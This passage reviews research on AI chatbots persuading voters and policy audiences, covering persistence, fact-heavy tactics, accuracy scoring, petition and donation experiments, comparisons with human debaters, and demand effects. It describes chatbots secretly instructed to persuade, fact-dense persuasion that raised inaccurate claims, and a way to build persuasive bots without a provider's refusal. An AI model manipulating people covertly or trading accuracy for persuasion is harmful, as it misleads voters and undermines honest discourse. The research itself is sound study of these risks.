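That estimate measures whether people whose ratings moved more during the chat were also further from their starting point a month later, and does not compare the randomised groups. For each point of immediate change, 0.34 points remained (0.23 to 0.44). For stated votes, the fraction of the change that remained was 0.50 for Harris and 0.63 for Trump. When the researchers assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, about a quarter of the change in ratings remained.

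However, this method can find persistence without any persuasion. Suppose a Trump supporter carelessly gives a rating of 80, corrects it to 90 when asked again eight minutes later, and answers 90 again in October. The chat had no effect, but the analysis would show a ten-point change that lasted in full. Lin and colleagues control for the first rating, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their simulations in support of the method don't resolve the problem either, because they assume that the chat caused every change that occurred during it.

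The comparison between the randomised groups is safer. By that measure, 26% of the original gap in ratings remained, or about three-quarters of a point, which is not distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a smaller effect in a smaller sample is hard to detect. People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris (0.4 to 5.5), but the difference for Trump was almost zero (0.04 points, −2.6 to 2.6). The share of the original effect that lasted could therefore be a third or close to zero.

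The follow-up took place in the last weeks of the campaign, when competing messages were most frequent. If those messages weakened the effect, it should have faded faster among people who followed the election news closely. Lin and colleagues found no clear sign of that, though they measured attention with a single question about the previous month.

### What made the chats persuasive

The first version of the paper covered only the American election and the Massachusetts measure. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published file of reviewers' reports and replies, one reviewer objected that the researchers had only observed which tactics correlated with persuasion. The researchers responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they took tactics away from the chatbot and measured how much less persuasive it became.

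Removing facts reduced persuasion the most. In this version, the instructions forbade specific facts about the candidates, as well as counterevidence and any persuasion based on reasons. The gap between the two groups' ratings fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The chatbot used imagery instead, and one reply compared Carney to a seasoned captain in rough seas and then to a skilled gardener. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot without facts.

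A reviewer called the restricted chatbot's prompt "extremely lobotomizing" and doubted that it could produce a sensible conversation. Lin and colleagues responded with sample replies, which are coherent but vague, and counts of the tactics each version used. The counts show that the restricted chatbot also did less to answer objections in advance and prompted less reflection. The experiment therefore shows that reasoned argument matters, and facts are probably a large part of that, but it can't isolate their effect.

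In Poland the researchers tested two other changes. One chatbot gave everybody generic arguments and only briefly acknowledged what the participant had written. Another received the participant's details but no advice on how to persuade. Their estimated effects were 1.6 and 1.8 points smaller than the ordinary chatbot's 9.9, and neither difference was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide, so tailoring could still account for up to six of the 9.9 points. The second result also means that the effects don't depend on the researchers' carefully written instructions, so a campaign with a plain prompt might do about as well.

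### Accuracy, and who got the worse facts

Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity model with web access score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris chatbot's, though the gap narrowed as the conversation went on. Statements for the right-leaning candidate also scored lower in Canada, by about two points with the ordinary chatbot, and in Poland, by about six.

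The American gap also appeared when the researchers gave the opening texts of 400 participants to 12 other models, including versions of Llama, Gemini and Grok. Taken together, these models' first replies for Trump scored 49 points lower than those for Harris.

Since an AI did the scoring, the researchers compared its ratings of 207 news links with those of three professional fact-checkers. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with each fact-checker's, slightly above the 0.62 between the fact-checkers themselves. The researchers also showed 80 of the chatbot statements, with the AI's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with each verdict. This second check is weaker because the raters judged whether the AI's verdict was fair instead of scoring the statement on their own.

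The examples that Lin and colleagues publish also suggest that the score measures slant as well as falsehood. Some low scores are for plain errors, such as the claim that Harris still supported Medicare for All, a single public health insurance plan that she had dropped. Others are for one-sidedness, although the researchers had asked the chatbots to be one-sided. A paragraph praising Harris for transparency scored 0 because the AI judged it subjective and one-sided, and a paragraph on Trump's education policies scored 20 partly for leaving out the criticisms of school vouchers. Some of the gap between the candidates may therefore reflect how readily the scoring model treats a favourable account of Trump as biased, although the agreement of Republican and Democratic raters makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

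Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that the chatbots' inaccuracies come from imbalances in what the models "know", but nobody tested that directly. It is also unclear whether the inaccuracies made the chatbots more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found no link between a conversation's accuracy and its effect, and the less accurate pro-Trump chatbot persuaded no better than its rival. But they never varied accuracy at random, so participants whose chatbots made more errors may have differed in other ways, including in what they asked about. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying".

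### The reviewers' objections

A reviewer first objected that people who sign up for online studies and agree to talk to a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than ordinary voters. Lin and colleagues published more detail about the participants and pointed to the same pattern in three countries. They also added a sentence to the paper acknowledging that people who opt in may show larger effects.

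In exploratory analyses, the effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among those more involved in politics. Both groups might be more likely than average to start a political conversation with a chatbot on their own, so a voluntary audience could be easier or harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments.

The same reviewer noted that real campaigns have to deal with distraction, cynicism and reluctance. In the experiment, 94% of the 2,457 Americans who completed the opening questions finished the study, whereas Obama's volunteers completed only 16% of their calls in 2012. In the revised paper, Lin and colleagues describe getting voters to engage, especially those on the other side, as a major challenge for anyone who wants to use such chatbots.

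The reviewers also questioned the size of the effect. One asked whether two or three points on a 100-point scale could matter in a national election full of competing messages. Another asked how many people had switched candidates, since a fall from 100 to 98 changes no vote. Lin and colleagues pointed to participants' stated votes and to the larger effects in Canada and Poland. They told the reviewers that chatbots like these could meaningfully influence elections if campaigns used them at scale. But they acknowledged in the paper that the effects, particularly in the American race, were not much larger than those of traditional political advertisements.

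Vargiu and Nai, who had reviewed the paper, went further in their commentary for *Nature*. They put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and wrote that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". That may be right for Canada, Poland and the Massachusetts measure, but it is hard to defend for the American presidential race. The two to three points they cite match the difference between two opposing chatbots, while an advertisement's effect is normally measured against seeing no advertisement. They add that it is unclear how the effects would carry over to settings where people can avoid or ignore the chatbot.

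Vargiu and Nai objected in their review that the American chatbot had two goals that could conflict, winning over the other candidate's supporters and keeping them from voting. Lin and colleagues agreed that the mixed message may have weakened the effect. If so, a chatbot with a single goal might have done better in the American race.

### What participants knew, and what nobody observed

According to the method description in the peer-review file, participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but the researchers told them that it was neutral and non-judgemental and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They learned only in the debriefing that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. This conflicts with a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), according to which participants were aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

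The introduction gave participants little reason to expect the chatbot to try to persuade them, which should weaken any wish to please the researchers with their answers. But someone who has just heard three rounds of arguments for Harris, and then sees the same question about Harris and Trump again, can probably guess what the study is about. Describing the chatbot as neutral may also have made its arguments more credible than those of a chatbot that a campaign openly runs.

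One reviewer asked for evidence of behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues replied that they had debriefed participants before the election for ethical reasons, to avoid affecting real votes. The results in all three countries therefore come from survey answers, and nobody checked whether any participant voted.

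## Chatbots arguing about policies, petitions and donations

Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued about politicians whom most participants already knew. Chatbots have moved opinions further on policies, where people often have weaker views and no party label to guide them. Researchers in Britain have also started offering participants a real petition to sign or real money to donate, to test whether they act on a new opinion. Much of this work comes from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

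### Nineteen models and 707 positions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three survey experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 UK adults gave 76,977 responses, as some took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a 0–100 scale and explained their view in writing. They then talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The 707 positions came from the left and the right, on subjects such as housing, strikes and immigration. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

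One conversation with the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with its position. These are points on the opinion scale, although Hackenburg and colleagues call them percentage points.

Both figures compare one chatbot with no argument. The comparable shifts in Lin and colleagues' experiments were 1.4 points in the United States and about five in Canada and Poland. Hovland's observation about remote issues probably explains part of the difference, because across 707 positions many participants must have met one they had hardly thought about.

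Much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message moved 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 did. A conversation with the same model added about three points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which deep conversations with bots worked no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the earlier studies with such results were smaller.

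A leaflet holds about 200 words, so the short message can also be roughly compared with the campaign mail tested in field experiments, which had an average effect close to zero near general elections. But the mail argued for candidates rather than policies.

The researchers went back to participants in the first experiment after a month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another.

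### What made the chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions. The table gives the main results in scale points.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
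| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |

The predicted gain from computation comes from a line fitted across 17 models. The gain held for open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, but size had no reliable effect among commercial models, which each company trains differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

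To build the second model, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from about six points to nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might refuse to help. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations had almost no effect on their persuasiveness.

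Personalisation mattered little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and explanation, and gave others details such as age, party and education as well, but no version gained more than one point.

They also tested eight sets of instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling a model to offer many facts worked best. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the factual instruction and fewer than ten without it.

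Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But they randomised the chatbot's instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change a conversation in other ways. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

### The cost in accuracy

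A version of GPT-4o with web access checked 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The factual instruction lowered that share from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

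Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combination of features. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The experiments do not show that falsehoods persuade better. A large Llama model told to make information up was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary factual instruction. But this was a weak test, because the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may make inaccurate ones because it runs out of good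 ones.

### Who would sit through it?

Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. They still call voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck", because it is unclear whether people will keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. They add that the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about.

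Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* collected reactions from two computer scientists who disagreed about how the artificial setting affects the results. Daniel Gayo Avello listed payment, informed consent and the restriction to one country among the study's limits. Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the measured effects are probably underestimates, because people in daily life meet AI-generated text continuously and may trust it more inside familiar products. He may be right, but the tiny effect Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of stealth persuasion counts against his view. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, called the chatbots "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

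### From opinions to signatures

Participants give up nothing by giving a rating, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. The experiments used ten real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Save the Children. Participants in the treatment group each discussed one petition with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers instructed the model to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The comparison group had a placebo conversation on a subject such as recycling.

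Everyone then had the chance to sign, which required entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and pressing a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, with newer models and instructions written to prompt action, it raised the share by 19.7 percentage points. These figures are not comparable with the 9.4 points from the *Science* study, which are points on a scale.

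The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave the organisation 8p more on average. They also clicked slightly more often in a dull task that raised money for it, but that result depended on one petition, about child poverty.

The researchers also let people redirect the money to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. After a persuasive conversation, participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the petition's organisation. When the second experiment offered a similar choice over 25p, the difference was 6.1 points.

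### Changing minds and prompting action

Researchers usually compare chatbots by how far they move opinions, but Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the chatbots that move opinions most also have the largest effect on behaviour. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first experiment and eight strategies in their second. The correlation between a chatbot's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Survey questions may therefore not be enough to identify the most dangerous persuaders.

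A correlation of 0.05 across fifteen combinations is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which leaves little variation for opinion change to explain. The comparison was between models and strategies, not petitions, so it cannot show whether the topics on which opinions moved most also drew the most signatures. In the first experiment, signing rose fairly consistently across the eight petitions.

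The evidence on factual argument is more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions. Yet the two approaches raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

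The most successful strategy, at 23.7 points, was to let the chatbot choose freely from all the other techniques. Helping people plan when and how they would act came second (21.2), followed by asking for gradually firmer commitments (20.6). Participants were more likely to say they had learned a lot in the conditions that changed opinions most, but not in those that produced the most signatures.

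Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. In an election, the extra signatures would correspond to higher turnout among a candidate's existing supporters.

That comparison has limits. Many supporters of a cause have never signed its petition because nobody has asked them, whereas almost everyone knows that a general election is happening. The comparison group in these experiments also got the chance to sign, but heard no argument for signing. Part of the effect may therefore come from reminding people why the petition exists, which a good leaflet could also do.

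Evidence from a working petition site points towards smaller effects. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which had added an AI tool that helps people write petitions. The tool changed the petitions' texts but not their outcomes. However, it did not talk to potential signers, so the study provides little evidence about AI in conversation.

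### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot's effect in a survey is easier to interpret when compared with a skilled person's effect in the same survey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

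The human opponents ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives effects in scale points relative to a placebo conversation.

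| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed the debaters the AI's instructions, how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. They learned to write longer messages with more facts, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

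When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The AI's checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12 with the limits.

The ban on pasting text may also have held the humans back, since a real campaign worker could use prepared answers. More important for elections, the AI's advantage depended on people reading a lot. Each participant received six or seven messages of about 294 words, nearly 2,000 words of political argument in total. In an exchange of short text messages, the same AI might do no better than a good human, though it could still hold far more conversations at once.

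For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI about something unrelated, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. The 14.7p difference (11.3 to 18.1) arose partly because the share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with Claude, and partly because those who gave also gave more.

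The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, because they usually raise money on streets and doorsteps, where people can see and hear them. Hackenburg and colleagues say people may be more persuasive, or less, when they speak. They also note that the participants had chosen to take part, that all the persuaders were strangers to them, and that £1 is a small stake. They did not test vote choice.

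In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), which is small but still distinguishable from zero. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. If a campaign had the same conversation with voters in January, about a seventh of the AI's effect might survive until November, even without any opposing messages.

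The economist Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. But low exposure could explain their absence just as well.

### A signature is not yet a vote

Signing a petition or donating a bonus is closer to voting than moving a slider from 40 to 50. Both have consequences outside the study, because the organisation receives a name and an email address, or the charity receives money that the participant could have kept. Like voting, each is a decision to act or not. Researchers can also observe the act instead of relying on what people say they would do.

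However, participants signed or gave minutes after the argument, with the form on the same screen, while a voter persuaded in September may not vote until November. In the fourth experiment with the canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversations and again asked how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations.

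Signing a petition also doesn't require people to reject an alternative. Someone can sign one against nuclear weapons and another for better treatment of pigs, and no rival chatbot argues the other side. Voting for one candidate means not voting for another, often one from a party the person has supported for years. The choice between the petition's organisation and GiveWell is a little closer to voting, but no one argued for GiveWell in the conversation, and probably few participants felt loyal to it.

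A petition signature includes the signer's name, and participants in a paid study know that researchers will see whether they donated. After ten minutes of agreeing with a polite chatbot, they may find it awkward to refuse to sign or donate. Votes are secret, so a voter can ignore the conversation without having to explain why.

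## Whether participants tell researchers what they want to hear

Most of the chatbot results come from asking participants the same question before a conversation and again minutes after it. Participants can easily guess the aim, and moving a slider a few points to be helpful or polite takes little effort. Demand effects, where people give the answers they think researchers want, could therefore inflate the results.

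Random assignment does not remove the problem. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, explain why with a short equation:

measured difference = real effect + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the comparison group

Demand effects cancel out only if both groups are equally inclined to give the answer they think researchers want. In a chatbot study they probably aren't, because someone who has just had a placebo conversation about autumn has no reason to shift their answer either way. In a study with two opposing chatbots, if everyone who hears the case for Harris shifts their answer one point towards her, and everyone who hears the case for Trump shifts theirs one point towards him, the measured gap grows by two points. That is a large share of the 2.9-point gap in the American part of Lin and colleagues' study.

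### Telling participants the hypothesis

One way to test how much demand effects matter is to cause one on purpose, by telling participants what the researchers expect to find. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) did this with randomly chosen participants while repeating five well-known experiments in online surveys of more than 12,000 people.

In one of the five, participants chose between two news items labelled with outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. The researchers told some participants that people were expected to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party, and told others that people were expected to pick a critical outlet because they like to be open-minded. The second message matters because a Republican who picks Fox News after hearing the first may simply like Fox News rather than be trying to please the researchers.

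Without any hint, 33% of participants could pick the correct hypothesis from a list afterwards. Telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, but the experiments' results barely changed. The only borderline change was in the opposite direction to the stated hypothesis, and it did not recur in the next survey.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about five in another. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus did not increase the effect.

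Some people might guess the purpose unprompted and play along, which would inflate the ordinary results too. To check, Mummolo and Peterson compared people who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment with those who had not. The guessers showed an effect six points larger in the next experiment, but the difference was not distinguishable from zero. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would raise a typical effect from about 18 points to 21. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that demand is unlikely to matter much except in studies looking for very small effects. That exception applies to the American presidential experiment, where the shift was 1.4 points per chatbot.

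### How far participants will go

De Quidt and his co-authors measured the largest effect that trying to please researchers could have on participants' choices. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they used 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. For a weak cue, they told participants that they expected people to give or invest more (or less) than they normally would. For a strong cue, they told participants that doing so would "do us a favor".

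People asked for more and people asked for less differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations with the weak cue and 0.6 with the strong one. When the researchers gave the same people a task twice, adding the strong cue, an outright request for a favour, the second time, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

The cues can also put limits on a treatment effect. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and some earned a cent for every 100 points. De Quidt and colleagues estimated the smallest effect that pay could have had by comparing paid people who were cued to work less with unpaid people who were cued to work more. They reversed the cues to estimate the largest. The effect ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 SD with weak cues and from 0.23 to 1.21 SD with strong ones, so pay increased effort even at the lowest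 estimate.

This method assumes that the deliberate cue is stronger than any hints already in the study. If so, demand could have moved an ordinary group by at most the gap between the two cues. Velez and colleagues' overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. A demand effect as large as the weak-cue gap would account for about a third of that, and one as large as the strong-cue gap would account for all of it.

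Later work mostly supports the view that the weak figure is closer to normal conditions. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed the participants' beliefs about the study but not their behaviour or attitudes, even in an experiment designed to change attitudes towards a group. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use strong cues to manufacture a result. The cues could not reverse a real effect, but in the larger online samples they could make one appear where none existed. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited.

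### Why a live chatbot might be different

None of these experiments included a conversation, and several of the reasons for their reassuring results apply less well to conversations. Mummolo and Peterson point out that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give when they meet participants in person. An online questionnaire has nobody to give such cues, but a chatbot is a polite conversation partner that could give them.

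Participants in an ordinary survey experiment also see only one version of the text, so they have to work out what the researchers are comparing. In a chatbot study, the repeated question makes the purpose much easier to guess, and probably far more than a third of participants can guess it.

*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses an objection by a researcher named Sood that Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effects because their participants weren't paying attention. Their data give this some support, since many people could not name the hypothesis minutes after reading it, especially in the Qualtrics samples, where the bonus had no effect. But someone who has typed replies to a chatbot for ten minutes will have noticed which side it was on.

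Limited evidence suggests that asking participants the same question twice does not greatly distort their answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston tested the practice in 2021 and recommended it, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that they relied on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. Repetition could also make persuasion look smaller than it is, since people who remember their first answer may stick to it to look consistent.

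### Clues from the chatbot studies

Better arguments made chatbots more persuasive, which should not happen much if participants were only trying to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues found one version of GPT-4o clearly more persuasive than another, and Lin and colleagues' chatbot lost more than half its effect when they stopped it from using facts and reasoned argument. The restricted chatbot argued for the same candidate, and participants answered the same question before and after. If its aim was equally obvious, the wish to please researchers can explain at most the effect that remained, which was 42% of the original in Canada and 22% in Poland. It would explain less if the restricted chatbot's vague praise persuaded anyone.

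The test is not conclusive, because participants may find it harder to politely contradict a chatbot that argues well. Their tendency to give the answers they think researchers want would then increase with the quality of the argument.

Some of the effect remained a month later in both groups' studies, though less certainly in the American presidential race. This also suggests real persuasion, because few people will remember which number they gave to please a researcher weeks earlier. The part that faded is harder to interpret, since it could have been politeness or a real change of mind that wore off.

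Participants may also try to please researchers when they donate real money, even though a donation costs them something. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to cues about what the researchers wanted about as much when real money was at stake as when the choice was hypothetical. Giving was among the tasks most open to influence. When people divided money with a stranger, those cued to give less gave 17% less than those cued to give more if the cue was weak, and 42% less if it was strong. Donating from a £1 bonus minutes after a chatbot has praised the charity is a similar decision. Petition signatures are harder to explain as politeness, because the organisation can contact the signer afterwards.

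The pattern of signatures is more informative than their number. If participants generally wanted to please the researchers, opinion change and signatures should have risen together, but Hackenburg and colleagues found little link between the two.

Opinions have also moved in studies where participants had less reason to suspect persuasion. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which people's opinions shifted modestly after they asked a chatbot about historical facts, even though nobody had instructed it to persuade them. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* covers another, in which researchers gave a model hidden instructions to answer as, for example, a radical left Democrat, and did not tell participants that it might be biased. Talking with the model also changed their opinions, though the subjects were obscure and few people had firm views on them.

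### What happens when people are warned

Two studies in which researchers warned people about the chatbot are harder to interpret. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources friendly to the other party. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of chat.

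Without a message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (16% to 40%). The share who abandoned the view altogether dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. ChatGPT was significantly more persuasive after a message that mentioned bias in general and said that AI companies try to correct it than after the partisan messages.

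Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a nonpartisan warning that AI models can be told to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and 15 other political topics, the warning reduced opinion change by 48% (37% to 60%). That figure is an average of percentages. In scale points, the average reduction was 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning, so whether the warning cut opinion change by half or by a quarter depends on how the results are averaged.

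Both percentages may also be too low as a share of real persuasion. The chatbots mostly argued against participants' first answers, so some of the change in the unwarned groups was probably extreme answers drifting towards the middle, as they usually do. A warning would not prevent that drift.

Orchinik and Rand's second experiment comes close to a direct test of demand effects. Some participants also learned which answer the AI had been told to argue for, so any who wanted to confirm that the chatbot was persuasive knew which way to move the slider. These participants' answers moved 3.5 points less than those of people without a warning (0.1 to 6.9), almost the same as the 3.2-point reduction (0 to 6.5) from the general warning.

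The fall in persuasion after a warning is evidence against a simple wish to go along with the chatbot. But the fall could itself be a demand effect. Participants who read that AI can manipulate people may suppose that the researchers hope to see some resistance, and report less change to oblige them. Neither study can rule this out, although DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts make it less likely. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more during the chat, which took more effort than they needed to give the expected answer at the end.

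If the warnings did make people more sceptical, there is a separate reason why survey results may not carry over to elections. Participants in the unwarned groups weren't told that the chatbot might be slanted, but voters would know who owned a campaign's chatbot, and the other side would have good reason to call it biased. Persuasion could then be a quarter to a half weaker in an election, even if every participant had answered honestly.

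### Paid attention and paid panels

Demand effects are easy to confuse with the effects of paying people to read arguments. Someone who reads 2,000 words of argument because a researcher is paying them may really change their mind and report it truthfully, but they would not have had the conversation without the fee. Concealing the study's purpose would reduce a demand effect but would not change this one.

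Researchers also tend to remove inattentive people before the experiment begins. Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of the 2,361 people they recruited for their housing experiment for failing attention or bot checks. In de Quidt and colleagues' study, about 10% of Mechanical Turk workers failed an attention test, compared with about 65% of people in an online panel chosen to resemble the American population. Many of the ordinary voters a chatbot reaches might therefore barely read what it writes.

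The other feature is the kind of person who joins a paid panel. Panel members don't seem unusually keen to please, since de Quidt and colleagues found nearly the same response to cues on Mechanical Turk as in the representative panel. They might still differ from other people in how easily they are persuaded. Lin and colleagues' reviewer suspected that they are easier to persuade, but Mummolo and Peterson cite research in which experienced participants showed smaller effects than newcomers, which suggests that they are harder to persuade. A sample that better resembles the electorate would help with this problem, but not with demand or attention.

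### How much of the gap demand could explain

A reasonable guess is that demand effects account for less than a third of chatbots' measured effects on views of policies and less familiar candidates. Mummolo and Peterson's worst case implies a share of about a seventh. Based on the weak cues in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, demand could account for up to about a third of Velez and colleagues' effect. Lin and colleagues' results with restricted chatbots suggest a maximum between a fifth and two-fifths. These figures come from very different tasks, and only the last involves chatbots.

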